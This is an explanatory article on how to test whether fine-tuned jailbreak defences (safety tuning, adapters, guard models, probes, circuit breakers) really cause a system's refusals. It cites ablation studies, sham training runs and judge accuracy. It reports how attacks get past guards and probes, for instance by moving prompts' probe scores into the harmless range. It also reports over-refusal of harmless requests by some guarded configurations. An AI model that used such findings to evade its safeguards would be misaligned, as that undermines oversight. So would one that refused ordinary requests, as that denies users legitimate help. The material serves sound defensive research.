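# How to tell whether a fine-tuned jailbreak defence carries the refusals credited to it

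## What it means for a jailbreak defence to carry refusals

A large language model refuses when it declines a user's request, usually because the request is for something harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a prompt so that a model gives a harmful answer it would otherwise withhold. Developers defend against jailbreaks partly by training components for the purpose, and they credit those components with the finished system's refusals.

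Whether a trained safety component is responsible for a system's refusals has to be tested, because a system with such a component can refuse nearly every harmful request without relying on it at all.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train chat models in stages. Pre-training produces a base model by training a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to follow requests, using examples of requests with good answers. Safety tuning teaches it which requests to decline. In supervised safety tuning, the model learns to reproduce refusals from examples that pair them with harmful requests. In preference-based safety tuning, people or another model compare candidate answers, and training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. The best-known preference method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A refusal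 may not come from safety tuning, since base models already decline some harmful requests.

From here on, "safety component" means any trained part that people credit with refusals. The four main kinds differ in how easy they are to remove.

| Component | What the developer trains | What "without it" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | The model's own parameters, through safety tuning | An earlier checkpoint, or a copy trained without the safety data |
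| Adapter | A small set of added weights, often a low-rank update (LoRA), while the original weights stay fixed | The same model with the adapter unloaded |
| Guard model | A separate classifier that blocks prompts or answers it scores as unsafe | The same model with the guard bypassed |
| Probe | A simple classifier on the model's internal activations | The same model with the probe disconnected |

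The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups safety tuning and adapters together as fine-tuning because both update parameters. Guards sit outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards built at Anthropic by fine-tuning language models on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. One screens the prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token and can stop it partway through. Probes need far less compute to run because they reuse activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe to screen all traffic first and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more compute.

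Developers usually combine these defences. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described its cyber safeguards as refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. It had already added classifiers on the model's activations with GPT-5.6.

### Why a low total leaves the credit open

The usual headline figure for a defence is its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an answer judged harmful. This rate describes the whole system. Sharma and colleagues, unusually, broke it down by running the same queries against several configurations. The queries were a random tenth of those from their red-teaming programme, in which paid outsiders had tried to break the guarded system. A helpful-only model, trained to be useful with no training to decline, gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the version with harmlessness training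 did so for about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier brought the figure to 2%, and using both classifiers brought it to 0.5%.

Safety training accounts for roughly 2 points of the 15.5-point drop on these prompts, though a reader who saw only the 0.5% might well have given it the credit. The prompts are unusual, however. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the 16% is so low because the red teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. The comparison also adds the layers in only one order, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would work in front of the helpful-only model.

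The same ambiguity affects comparisons between guards. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that one guarded system refused 100 times out of 100, with 99 of those refusals coming from its guard, while another refused 91 times out of 100, with none coming from its guard.

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI links the model's greater robustness to new safety training techniques, citing tests in which Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But two successive flagship models probably differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the tests are more direct evidence of Astra's greater robustness than of its cause. The cause doesn't matter to a customer who only wants a robust system, but it matters to a developer who plans to use the same training on a smaller model, or to switch off a classifier because the training seems to have made it redundant.

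An argument can also use attribution as a premise. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older guard system with a newer one. They counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 red-team queries for the older system and 2 in 226,000 for the newer. The two systems protected different Claude models, but they judged that this hardly affected the comparison, because the earlier Anthropic work had shown that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That may be right, and the 16-to-0.5 breakdown supports it, but the comparison between the two guards is only as reliable as that earlier attribution.

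The stakes are highest in a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following British defence standards, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant and warned that safeguards "might soon become load bearing for safe deployment". Their red team attacks refusal training and classifiers together, while a separate exercise measures account bans. One premise is that the safeguards tested are a conservative stand-in for those deployed. If the developer later replaces the classifier with a cheaper one, whether the old red-team results still apply depends on how much of the resistance came from the old classifier, which a test of the combined safeguards can't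 show.

### The effect of a component

The quantity to estimate is a difference between two refusal rates, where the refusal rate is the share of prompts that the system declines to answer:

```
effect = P(refusal with the component) − P(refusal without it)
```

Both terms must be measured on the same prompts under the same attack, and the result holds only for that combination. The second term can vary widely with wording. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent fixed. With eight tries per request, the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of them at least once in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect. Even a very good guard could add almost no refusals on the blunt set, because the model answered so few of those requests without one. The number of tries also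 matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists it among the conditions on which jailbreak success depends, along with the threat model, the evaluator and the defence setting.

For a guard that only blocks prompts or passes them on unchanged, the effect simplifies to the share of prompts that the guard blocks *and* the model would have answered. Blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway adds nothing. On Karne's most indirect wordings, the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of all requests but only 4% of the 340 that Gemma answered. That is about 14 of 647 requests, so the guard's effect is about 2 percentage points, roughly a seventh of its flag rate.

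The difference in refusal rates with and without a component should be reported for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a component that blocks everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts. Sharma and colleagues tested improved classifiers on held-out jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. They reported that the guarded system refused over 95% of the attempts, against 14% without the classifiers, a difference of at least 81 percentage points. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Their earlier prototype, which the red teamers attacked, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74 to 100% of matched harmless requests.

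### Four claims that are easy to run together

Saying that a component "provides" a system's refusals could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Necessity* is the claim that refusals fall when the component is removed. Suppose a model refuses 94 of 100 harmful prompts with a safety adapter and 91 without it. The adapter was present for all 94 refusals, but removing it reduced the total by only 3. A load-bearing component, by contrast, is one whose removal would cause the model to lose refusals of harmful requests under the conditions the developer claims.

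*Sufficiency* is the claim that adding the component produces refusals. Suppose a model without safety tuning refuses 5 of the 100 prompts, then refuses 88 after the same adapter is added. This is compatible with the disappointing removal result. The adapter can produce refusals, but something else in the original model was already producing them or took over once the adapter was removed.

Whether necessity or sufficiency matters depends on what the developer plans to remove. A developer who wants to remove the adapter needs to know whether it is necessary for the refusals. If the plan is to keep the adapter and remove everything else, the developer needs evidence closer to sufficiency, from tests on the model that would remain.

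Neither claim rules out a component that makes the model refuse more requests of every kind. *Selectivity* is the claim that the component acts only on harmful requests. Suppose a guard raises refusals of harmful prompts from 20 to 95 in 100, and refusals of cooking questions from 1 to 80 in 100. The guard is necessary for most of the harmful-prompt refusals, but it is a poor detector of harm. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. In practice, selectivity is a matter of degree, and most developers tolerate a little over-refusal.

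*Stability* is the claim that the dependence survives a change of attack. Suppose that removing a probe reduces refusals by 60 in 100 when the requests are plain, but by only 2 in 100 when the same requests arrive inside a jailbreak. The dependence is then not stable. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar result. It tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 chosen because its weak alignment gives a defence room to fail. One probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the attacked prompts because the attack had moved their scores into the range for harmless text. The guard model did much better against one attack, cutting its success rate from 0.74 to 0.03, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget had a success rate of 0.19.

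### How refusals and harm get scored

All of this requires counting refusals. People can do this by reading the answers, but studies with thousands of answers mostly use one of three automatic methods.

Phrase matching is the oldest way to detect refusals and takes the least compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used it on about 215,000 responses, counting an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of 30 stock refusal phrases, had at least ten characters and didn't open with an error message. This method wrongly counts an answer that opens with an apology and then complies as a refusal, and a polite evasion that uses none of the phrases as a jailbreak. It also suited older models better. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, whereas newer models varied their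 wording and gave reasons.

A second method is a classifier trained for the task. The classifier from HarmBench, a common benchmark, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Another option is a model judge, which is a general chat model given written grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked both against human labels on 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier found 97% of the responses that people had labelled harmful, though about one in six of its positives was wrong. Three model judges found between 6% and 65%. The choice of judge alone could therefore greatly raise or lower the attack success rate measured on the same responses.

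Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports better results for model judges. On 400 labelled responses, the best judge, which splits the harmful question into sub-questions and scores each, agreed with humans 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. Judges that gave one overall verdict did worse. Mu ran the judges on an "uncensored" model so that they wouldn't refuse to grade harmful text, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. False positives inflate an attack's score more when the attack gets many tries and one flagged answer counts as success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the best reported score had the worst score after adjusting for judge error.

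Even with perfect judges, attack success rate would not equal one minus the refusal rate, because a model can avoid causing harm without refusing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training, used for GPT-5, that rewards safe partial help instead of outright refusal, so a model can do what its developer wants without refusing or causing harm. Researchers also define refusal differently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply that stays on topic but omits the dangerous specifics as a refusal, while *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) counts only explicit rejection and classifies other safe answers separately. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls compliance with a disclaimer a "partial refusal", while *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) counts harmful content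 with heavy caveats as harmful. Sharma and colleagues' 95% and 14% are jailbreak success rates subtracted from 100%, so those figures count useless answers as blocks.

A judge's errors are tolerable when measuring a component's effect if the error rates are the same with and without the component. If the judge recognises a share *s* of real refusals and wrongly labels a share *f* of other answers as refusals, the measured effect is (*s* − *f*) times the true one, which is too small but has the right sign as long as *s* exceeds *f*. But the error rates can change if the component changes *how* the model declines. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) switched off a set of refusal-related features late in the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT, and formal refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 75%. Of the missing 25 points, 15 had become deflections, in which the model changed the subject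 or the framing, and 10 were neither refusals nor deflections. A phrase matcher would probably record a loss of 25 points. A judge of harm would record a loss of at most 10, provided the deflections are harmless.

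## How much a model refuses before safety training

A component's effect is the refusal rate with the component minus the rate without it. Developers can easily assume the second rate instead of measuring it. A developer who assumes it is near zero will credit safety training with nearly every refusal by the finished model. Researchers can check this assumption by giving harmful requests to the base model.

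### Refusals in three base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran this check on three open models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each base model and its chat version (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1) 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They counted refusals by matching stock opening phrases, and read outputs as a check.

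On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat models refused 90% and 3%.

The base models refused 48% of requests on average and the chat models refused 90%, so chat tuning accounts for 42 points, or 47% of the chat models' refusals. The averages don't show exactly how many requests both versions refused, but the overlap must be between 38 (48 + 90 − 100) and 48 of every 100. Tuning therefore added between 42 and 52 refusals per 100 requests and removed between 0 and 10. A developer could also report that tuning closed 81% of the gap, by dividing the 42 by the 52 of every 100 requests that the base models had not refused. That figure is correct too, but it measures how thorough the tuning was, so the 47% is the better measure of how much credit tuning deserves for the chat models' refusals.

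Even the 42-point difference is the effect of chat tuning as a whole, which teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse. The base models may also have rambled instead of giving harmful answers to the 52 requests they didn't refuse. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) asked people to rate four untuned base models' replies to ordinary instructions, and the raters rejected 94% to 99% of the replies. Comparing attack success rates could therefore give chat tuning much less credit than comparing refusal rates, or even show an increase in harmful answers.

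A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Base models continue text, so the researchers had to lay out each request as a dialogue. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual opening text, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, so that it wouldn't influence the base model. The LLaMA comparison therefore seems to have changed both the prompt and the weights.

According to a reply under the post, Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format and 100% when the prompt opened with Vicuna's description. Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. Changing the prompt added 87 percentage points, about twice what chat tuning added on average in the main experiment. Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on the exact base-model rates,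 and stress only that base models refuse a significant amount by default.

### Whether chat tuning strengthened refusal or added it

If chat tuning amplified a mechanism that pre-training had already put in the weights, some of that mechanism should remain after a developer removes the tuning, but much less may remain if the tuning built a new one.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the difference using a "refusal direction", a technique from Arditi and colleagues. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this vector to the activations should induce refusals, and removing the part of the activations that lies along it should prevent them.

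They computed one such vector from each base model and another from its chat version, and applied both to the base model. If chat tuning had created refusal from scratch, the chat model's vector should have had little effect on the base model.

In the Qwen and Gemma base models, adding either vector raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and made the models refuse harmless ones too. Cancelling the direction nearly eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that chat tuning had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

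LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Adding a vector still induced refusals, but the base model's vector often produced incompetent ones. Cancelling the direction hardly changed how often the LLaMA 1 base model refused harmful requests. In Vicuna, cancelling the chat model's vector suppressed refusals, but cancelling the base model's vector did not. LLaMA 1 refused in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. The researchers thought chat tuning had added something new here, though they were less sure. LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and 32 instruction pairs may have given a poor estimate of whatever direction it uses.

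The successful transfer is good evidence that the base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma share a representation. But it doesn't reduce the credit due to chat tuning. Even if chat tuning only strengthens an existing mechanism, it is still necessary for every refusal that the weaker mechanism would have missed.

### Chatbot refusals in the pre-training data

The main objection is that safety training may already have influenced the base models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its conversations have since spread across the web, where developers collect pre-training text. A base model trained later could have learned refusals from those transcripts, in which case part of the 48% would come indirectly from OpenAI's safety training. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 1a3orn (2025) notes that models from other developers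 sometimes output the claim that OpenAI trained them, and argues that they can acquire standard refusals in the same way.

One commenter on the base-model post suspected that developers had given some so-called base models safety tuning before release. Lawrence Chan pointed to how developers prepare pre-training data. Qwen2's developers had included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and a commenter expected the same of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of their corpus, which could make refusal a more likely continuation by removing examples of compliance. Kissane and colleagues added the point to their limitations.

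LLaMA 1 serves as a control for contamination of the training data by ChatGPT-style refusals. All of its web scrapes date from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Its other sources, such as books and code, make up less than 10% of the data and probably contain no such refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. One commenter had guessed that filtering was the main explanation but withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1. They still found it plausible that filtering and contamination explain much of why newer base models refuse so fluently. Another commenter found the refusals unsurprising because assistants often refuse harmful instructions, so a model predicting what an "assistant" will write next should sometimes refuse too. A reply suggested that a "henchman" would be less likely to refuse.

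The LLaMA 1 control shows that a base model can refuse without having been trained on ChatGPT's refusals. But LLaMA 1 is also the model whose refusal mechanism looked different after chat tuning. The evidence that chat tuning only strengthened an existing mechanism comes entirely from Qwen and Gemma, whose pre-training data may include chatbot text. Their base and chat versions may share a mechanism because both learned from that text.

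Later measurements vary widely between models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports base-model refusal rates from 16% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Llama-3-8B. The best counter-evidence comes from OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the models' pre-training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested OLMo checkpoints on 60 harmful prompts from the benchmark AdvBench. The base checkpoint showed little refusal, and cancelling its estimated refusal direction changed almost nothing. All four later checkpoints, starting with the one after supervised fine-tuning, refused nearly every prompt. Almost all the refusals on those prompts can be credited to post-training, although the checkpoints differ in too many ways to credit any single stage.

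Some researchers now deliberately include safety training in pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models trained from scratch with and without safety reflections in pre-training. Before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 9.89% for the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions with reflections. Anyone who used either version with reflections as the "before" model would underestimate the effect of later safety tuning, because the model had already had some safety training.

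### How few refusal examples suffice

Chat tuning trains a model both to answer and to refuse. An and colleagues separated the two by tuning base models on sets of 1,000 ordinary examples, with 0, 100, 200 or 500 refusals of harmful requests mixed in. The ordinary examples came from three public datasets: Alpaca, whose answers GPT-4 wrote; Dolly, which people wrote; and LIMA, a curated mixture of web and handwritten material. They used a model to count refusals on four sets of harmful requests. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions worded to resemble unsafe ones.

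The table gives refusal rates for two of the four models, before and after adding 100 refusal examples. The last column is the increase divided by the final rate, which is the share of harmful-request refusals that can be credited to the added examples.

| Base model and ordinary data | Harmful, 0 → 100 refusals | Harmless, 0 → 100 refusals | Share credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 32% → 86% | 7% → 19% | 63% |
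| Gemma-2-9B, Dolly | 16% → 89% | 7% → 16% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B, LIMA | 41% → 71% | 14% → 16% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 20% → 85% | 6% → 20% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B, Dolly | 13% → 87% | 6% → 9% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B, LIMA | 25% → 68% | 4% → 8% | 63% |

The first 100 refusals, about a tenth of the data, produced most of the increase in the refusal rate. For Gemma-2-9B with Alpaca, going from 100 to 500 refusals raised the refusal rate by only 6 percentage points on harmful requests and 9 on harmless ones. A developer with a very large safety dataset therefore can't assume that most of it affects the refusal rate. But these were mostly plain requests, and a larger dataset might help more against jailbreaks. Even without jailbreaks, the Gemma model with 100 refusals declined 97% of AdvBench requests but only 59% of HarmBench ones.

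For a single base model, the share credited to the same 100 refusals ranges from 42% to 82%, depending on the ordinary data used with them. This may be because ordinary data can also contain refusals. GPT-4 may well have declined some Alpaca prompts, whereas the handwritten Dolly set gave the lowest starting refusal rate in all four models. That doesn't explain why LIMA gave a higher starting rate than Alpaca in three of the four.

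An and colleagues also tested a method they call Response Tuning, which deletes the requests and trains on the answers alone, so no training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. With 500 refusals among the Alpaca answers, Gemma-2-9B still refused 88% of harmful requests, close to the 92% it reached with paired examples. It also refused 32% of the XSTest questions. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones must have come largely from pre-training, perhaps with some help from the refusals, which stated the policy behind them. Under the same conditions, Mistral-7B refused only 49% of harmful requests and the smaller Gemma-2-2B only 45%.

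1a3orn tested whether a model could learn moral refusals from fine-tuning data that contained none. To avoid the contamination problem, 1a3orn tested for refusals that a typical chatbot wouldn't give. The experiment fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model on 6,000 examples, of which 45% were ordinary questions and answers, 45% expressed Catholic beliefs without refusing anything, and 10% were refusals for non-moral reasons, such as a question being gibberish or needing live information. The model then refused 80% of about 40 requests that conflict with Catholic teaching, such as arguing in favour of abortion, and 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to it.

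Without the examples of non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17% of the conflicting requests and deflected or half-answered another 17%. It seems to have needed examples of how to refuse, but they didn't have to be refusals on moral grounds.

Pre-training text contains many examples of Catholics refusing to do things, so 1a3orn repeated the experiment with an invented religion that worships grass and forbids monoculture. The resulting model refused about 60% of the requests that broke the religion's rules. The test sets were small, and 1a3orn doesn't consider model judges particularly reliable, though the 80% figure matched a manual reading of examples.

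The Catholic experiment complicates any comparison with a model trained "without safety data". A developer might delete every refusal of a harmful request from a dataset but keep examples where the model states its values or refuses unclear questions. Judging by that result, training on those examples could be enough to make the model refuse many harmful requests anyway.

### Choosing the comparison model

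There are four common candidates for the "without" model, and they support different claims.

| Comparison model | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Whether the refusals depend on post-training as a whole | Mixes safety tuning with learning to chat, and the rate depends heavily on the prompt |
| Same base, instruction-tuned without safety data | Whether the refusals depend on the safety data | The remaining data may still teach refusal |
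| Helpful-only model | How much harm the safeguards have to prevent | Training towards compliance may take refusals below their level before safety tuning |
| Same model with the module off | Whether the system's refusals depend on an adapter, guard or probe | Unavailable when the safety training changed the model's own weights |

For safety tuning in the weights, the closest baseline is the instruction-tuned model, provided the researcher trains it. Official instruction-tuned releases are poor substitutes because their developers don't disclose the alignment data and, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports, their refusal behaviour varies widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of clearly harmful queries, so a safety dataset would look very effective compared with that model, and much less effective compared with a release that already refuses most of them. Even a baseline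 trained by the researcher will have had less training than the finished model unless the researcher adds a sham training run, which uses the same method and amount of data without the safety objective.

Helpful-only models are used to study what a model can do without its safeguards, which is a different question from how much it refused before safety training. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, define the "safety gap" as the difference between what open models are trained to refuse and what they can do with their safeguards removed. They score each model by multiplying its accuracy on hazardous chemistry questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The gap widened with size across Llama-3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters.

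A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that safety training causes more refusals in the larger model. If safeguards cut compliance from 90% to 10% in two models, one with 40% accuracy and the other with 80%, the gap is 32 points for the first and 64 for the second, although the effect on refusals is the same. In the Llama-3 tests, compliance also rose most in the larger models, so accuracy and refusals probably both contributed. The gap helps judge how much harm could result if safeguards fail, but the compliance rates on their own are needed to tell how many refusals safety training causes.

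How often a helpful-only model refuses also depends on how the developer makes it. Leaving out refusal training may leave the refusals learned in pre-training in place, which is why one commenter on the base-model post argued that such a model doesn't fully test for dangerous capabilities. Training a model to comply removes more of these refusals, but the resulting model can no longer be used to estimate what the original would have done without safety tuning.

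For an adapter, guard or probe, the developer can switch the module off in the deployed system and measure how often the system still refuses. If the chat model behind a guard already refuses 90% of harmful requests, the guard can add at most 10 percentage points. The same guard might add far more in front of a helpful-only model, but that would be evidence that the guard can produce refusals on its own, not that the deployed system needs it to refuse.

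## Training runs that differ only in the safety component

Unloading an adapter shows how much the adapter adds to a system, but not which part of its training produced that effect. Fine-tuning changes many things at once, including the style and length of a model's answers, its general capability and its willingness to answer. Any of these changes can lower an attack success rate. For example, a model that has become worse at chemistry gives fewer harmful chemistry answers, and one that has learned to reply in two sentences seldom gives usable instructions.

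### Building a sham run

With a sham run, which leaves out the safety objective, a researcher can split the total change in refusal rate between the starting model and the fully trained one into two parts:

```
full − start = (full − sham) + (sham − start)
```

The first bracket is the effect of the safety objective, and the second is the effect of training the model further. The second can have either sign. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* that standard supervised fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. When it does, comparing the finished model with the starting model understates the safety objective's effect. If the extra training makes the model more reluctant to answer, the same comparison overstates that effect.

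The two runs need the same starting checkpoint, optimiser settings, number of steps and amount of data, and, if they train an adapter, the same adapter size and placement. Replacing the safety examples with harmless requests and helpful answers, in the same format and of similar length, is better than deleting them, because deletion means the sham model trains on less text or sees the remaining text more often. Length matters because refusals tend to be short, so a model trained on many of them also learns to answer briefly.

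The replacement examples must not teach refusal by another route, as the non-moral refusals did in 1a3orn's Catholic experiment.

Two runs that differ only in random seed can end with different refusal rates, so the gap between the full and sham runs should exceed the gap between seeds. Even testing a single checkpoint twice can give different answers. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, retested one of their tuned Gemma models on matched hardware and software, it switched from refusal to compliance on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

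### A near-sham arm in latent adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. Latent adversarial training applies the disturbance to the model's activations instead of to the prompt. In its standard form, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low under the worst disturbance of limited size:

```
minimise over weights:  Σ  max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε  of  Loss( g(f(x) + δ), y )
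```

Here *f* stands for the layers below the disturbance δ, *g* for the layers above it, and *y* for the answer the model should give to prompt *x*. The developer doesn't need example attack prompts, so the method might help against attacks that nobody has written yet.

Xing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak*, trained adapters with a variant of this method on five open models, using three seeds for each. Their loss combines a harmless term (weight 0.7), which trains the model on 1,000 ordinary requests and answers, with an adversarial term (weight 0.3), which trains it to refuse 1,000 harmful requests while its activations are disturbed by a random amount. An attack of the same kind, re-optimised for each defended model, succeeded 12.37% of the time on average, compared with 94.13% for the undefended models.

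Training on the harmless term alone reportedly left attack success at 85.62%. If so, further tuning on ordinary data accounts for about 8.5 points of the 81.8-point drop, and the adversarial term accounts for the other 73.3.

The harmless-only arm is close to a sham run, but it omits both the refusals of harmful requests and the disturbance to the activations. An extra run on the same harmful requests and refusals, with the activations left alone, would separate their effects. Ordinary refusal training might account for a good part of the 73 points. Blanket refusal also remains a possible explanation, since Xing and colleagues didn't test whether the defended models still answered harmless requests.

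### Circuit breakers, a defence trained as an adapter

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a LoRA adapter to disrupt a chat model's internal processing of harmful content, whatever prompt led to it. The proposed defence doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The training uses two sets of text. The harmful set contains requests and answers written by an uncensored model. The researchers filtered out close matches to HarmBench's test behaviours. The harmless set, or retain set, contains ordinary conversations and the safe questions from XSTest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused many harmful requests, so the researchers added examples of refusals to its retain set to make sure it would keep refusing them.

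The loss compares the activations of the model with the adapter against those of the original model on the same text:

```
rerouting loss = max(0, cos(new, original))       on harmful text
retain loss    = ‖new − original‖                 on harmless text
total, step t  = α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss  +  α(t/2T) · retain loss
```

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, and taking the maximum with 0 stops this once they reach a right angle. The retain loss penalises any change in the activations for harmless text. All the weight is on rerouting at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the last step *T*. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one processor.

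Adding the adapter cut average attack success across direct requests and nine kinds of attack from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison model is the same chat model without the adapter, so the adapter caused these drops. Their size varied greatly with the attack. For Llama, the success rate of direct requests fell only from 12.4% to 1.2%, because the model's existing training already stopped most harmful answers. When the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%.

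The drops are in harmful answers, though, and much of what replaces those answers isn't refusal. Under attack, the model with circuit breakers often starts the harmful answer and then produces meaningless text. To count refusals by these models, Zou and colleagues had to look for improbable text as well as stock phrases. A developer could fairly claim that the adapter blocks harmful answers under attack, but would need other evidence to claim that it is responsible for the system's refusals.

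Zou and colleagues also released results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it outscored the original model on capability tests. We can't credit its extra robustness to circuit breakers without comparing it to a version that lacks only circuit breakers.

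### What the circuit-breaker ablations rule out

Damage to the models from training is unlikely to explain the drop in attack success, because capability scores barely changed. Llama went from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8 to 68.3. Blanket refusal doesn't explain the drop either. On 500 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama's from 2.2% to 6.2%. Llama's rate nearly tripled, but a rise of 4 points is too small to explain a 34-point drop in attack success.

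Llama's robustness did not depend on the refusals in its retain set. When Zou and colleagues retrained the model without them, average attack success over six test conditions fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, though the model lost some capability. The harmful set contributed more directly to robustness. For Llama, the researchers had deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers, because a visible request tended to trigger the model's existing refusals. Without this step, attack success was 5.8%.

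Separate adapters were also trained on each of six categories of harm. Each Llama adapter worked best on its own category, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over to the others better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. If any short run with this loss were enough to produce the robustness, the category would have made no difference. The argument is weaker for Mistral, where robustness carried over between categories more easily.

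Changing where the loss sends the harmful activations had mixed results. On Llama, one random-target loss reached 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the right-angle version, and two others failed to train. On Mistral, two random-target losses reached 2.8% and 6.1%, both below the standard version's 7.0%, but they reduced capability. The protection evidently doesn't require one particular destination, at least in Mistral.

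The comparison with probes tests whether the activations have to change. Zou and colleagues used the same training data to train the probes, which are classifiers that detect harmfulness from the original model's activations at every token of an answer. When a probe flagged a token, the system stopped the answer and gave a refusal instead. They set the thresholds so that the probes and the circuit breakers wrongly blocked about the same share of WildChat requests.

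| Average attack success over five test conditions | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The better probe achieved 96% of the circuit breakers' reduction on Mistral and 87% on Llama, without changing the weights. Information already in the original activations was therefore enough to get most of the benefit on these tests, which weakens the case for crediting the rerouting itself. But the attackers didn't know about the probes or optimise against them, so the true gap between the probes and the circuit breakers may be wider.

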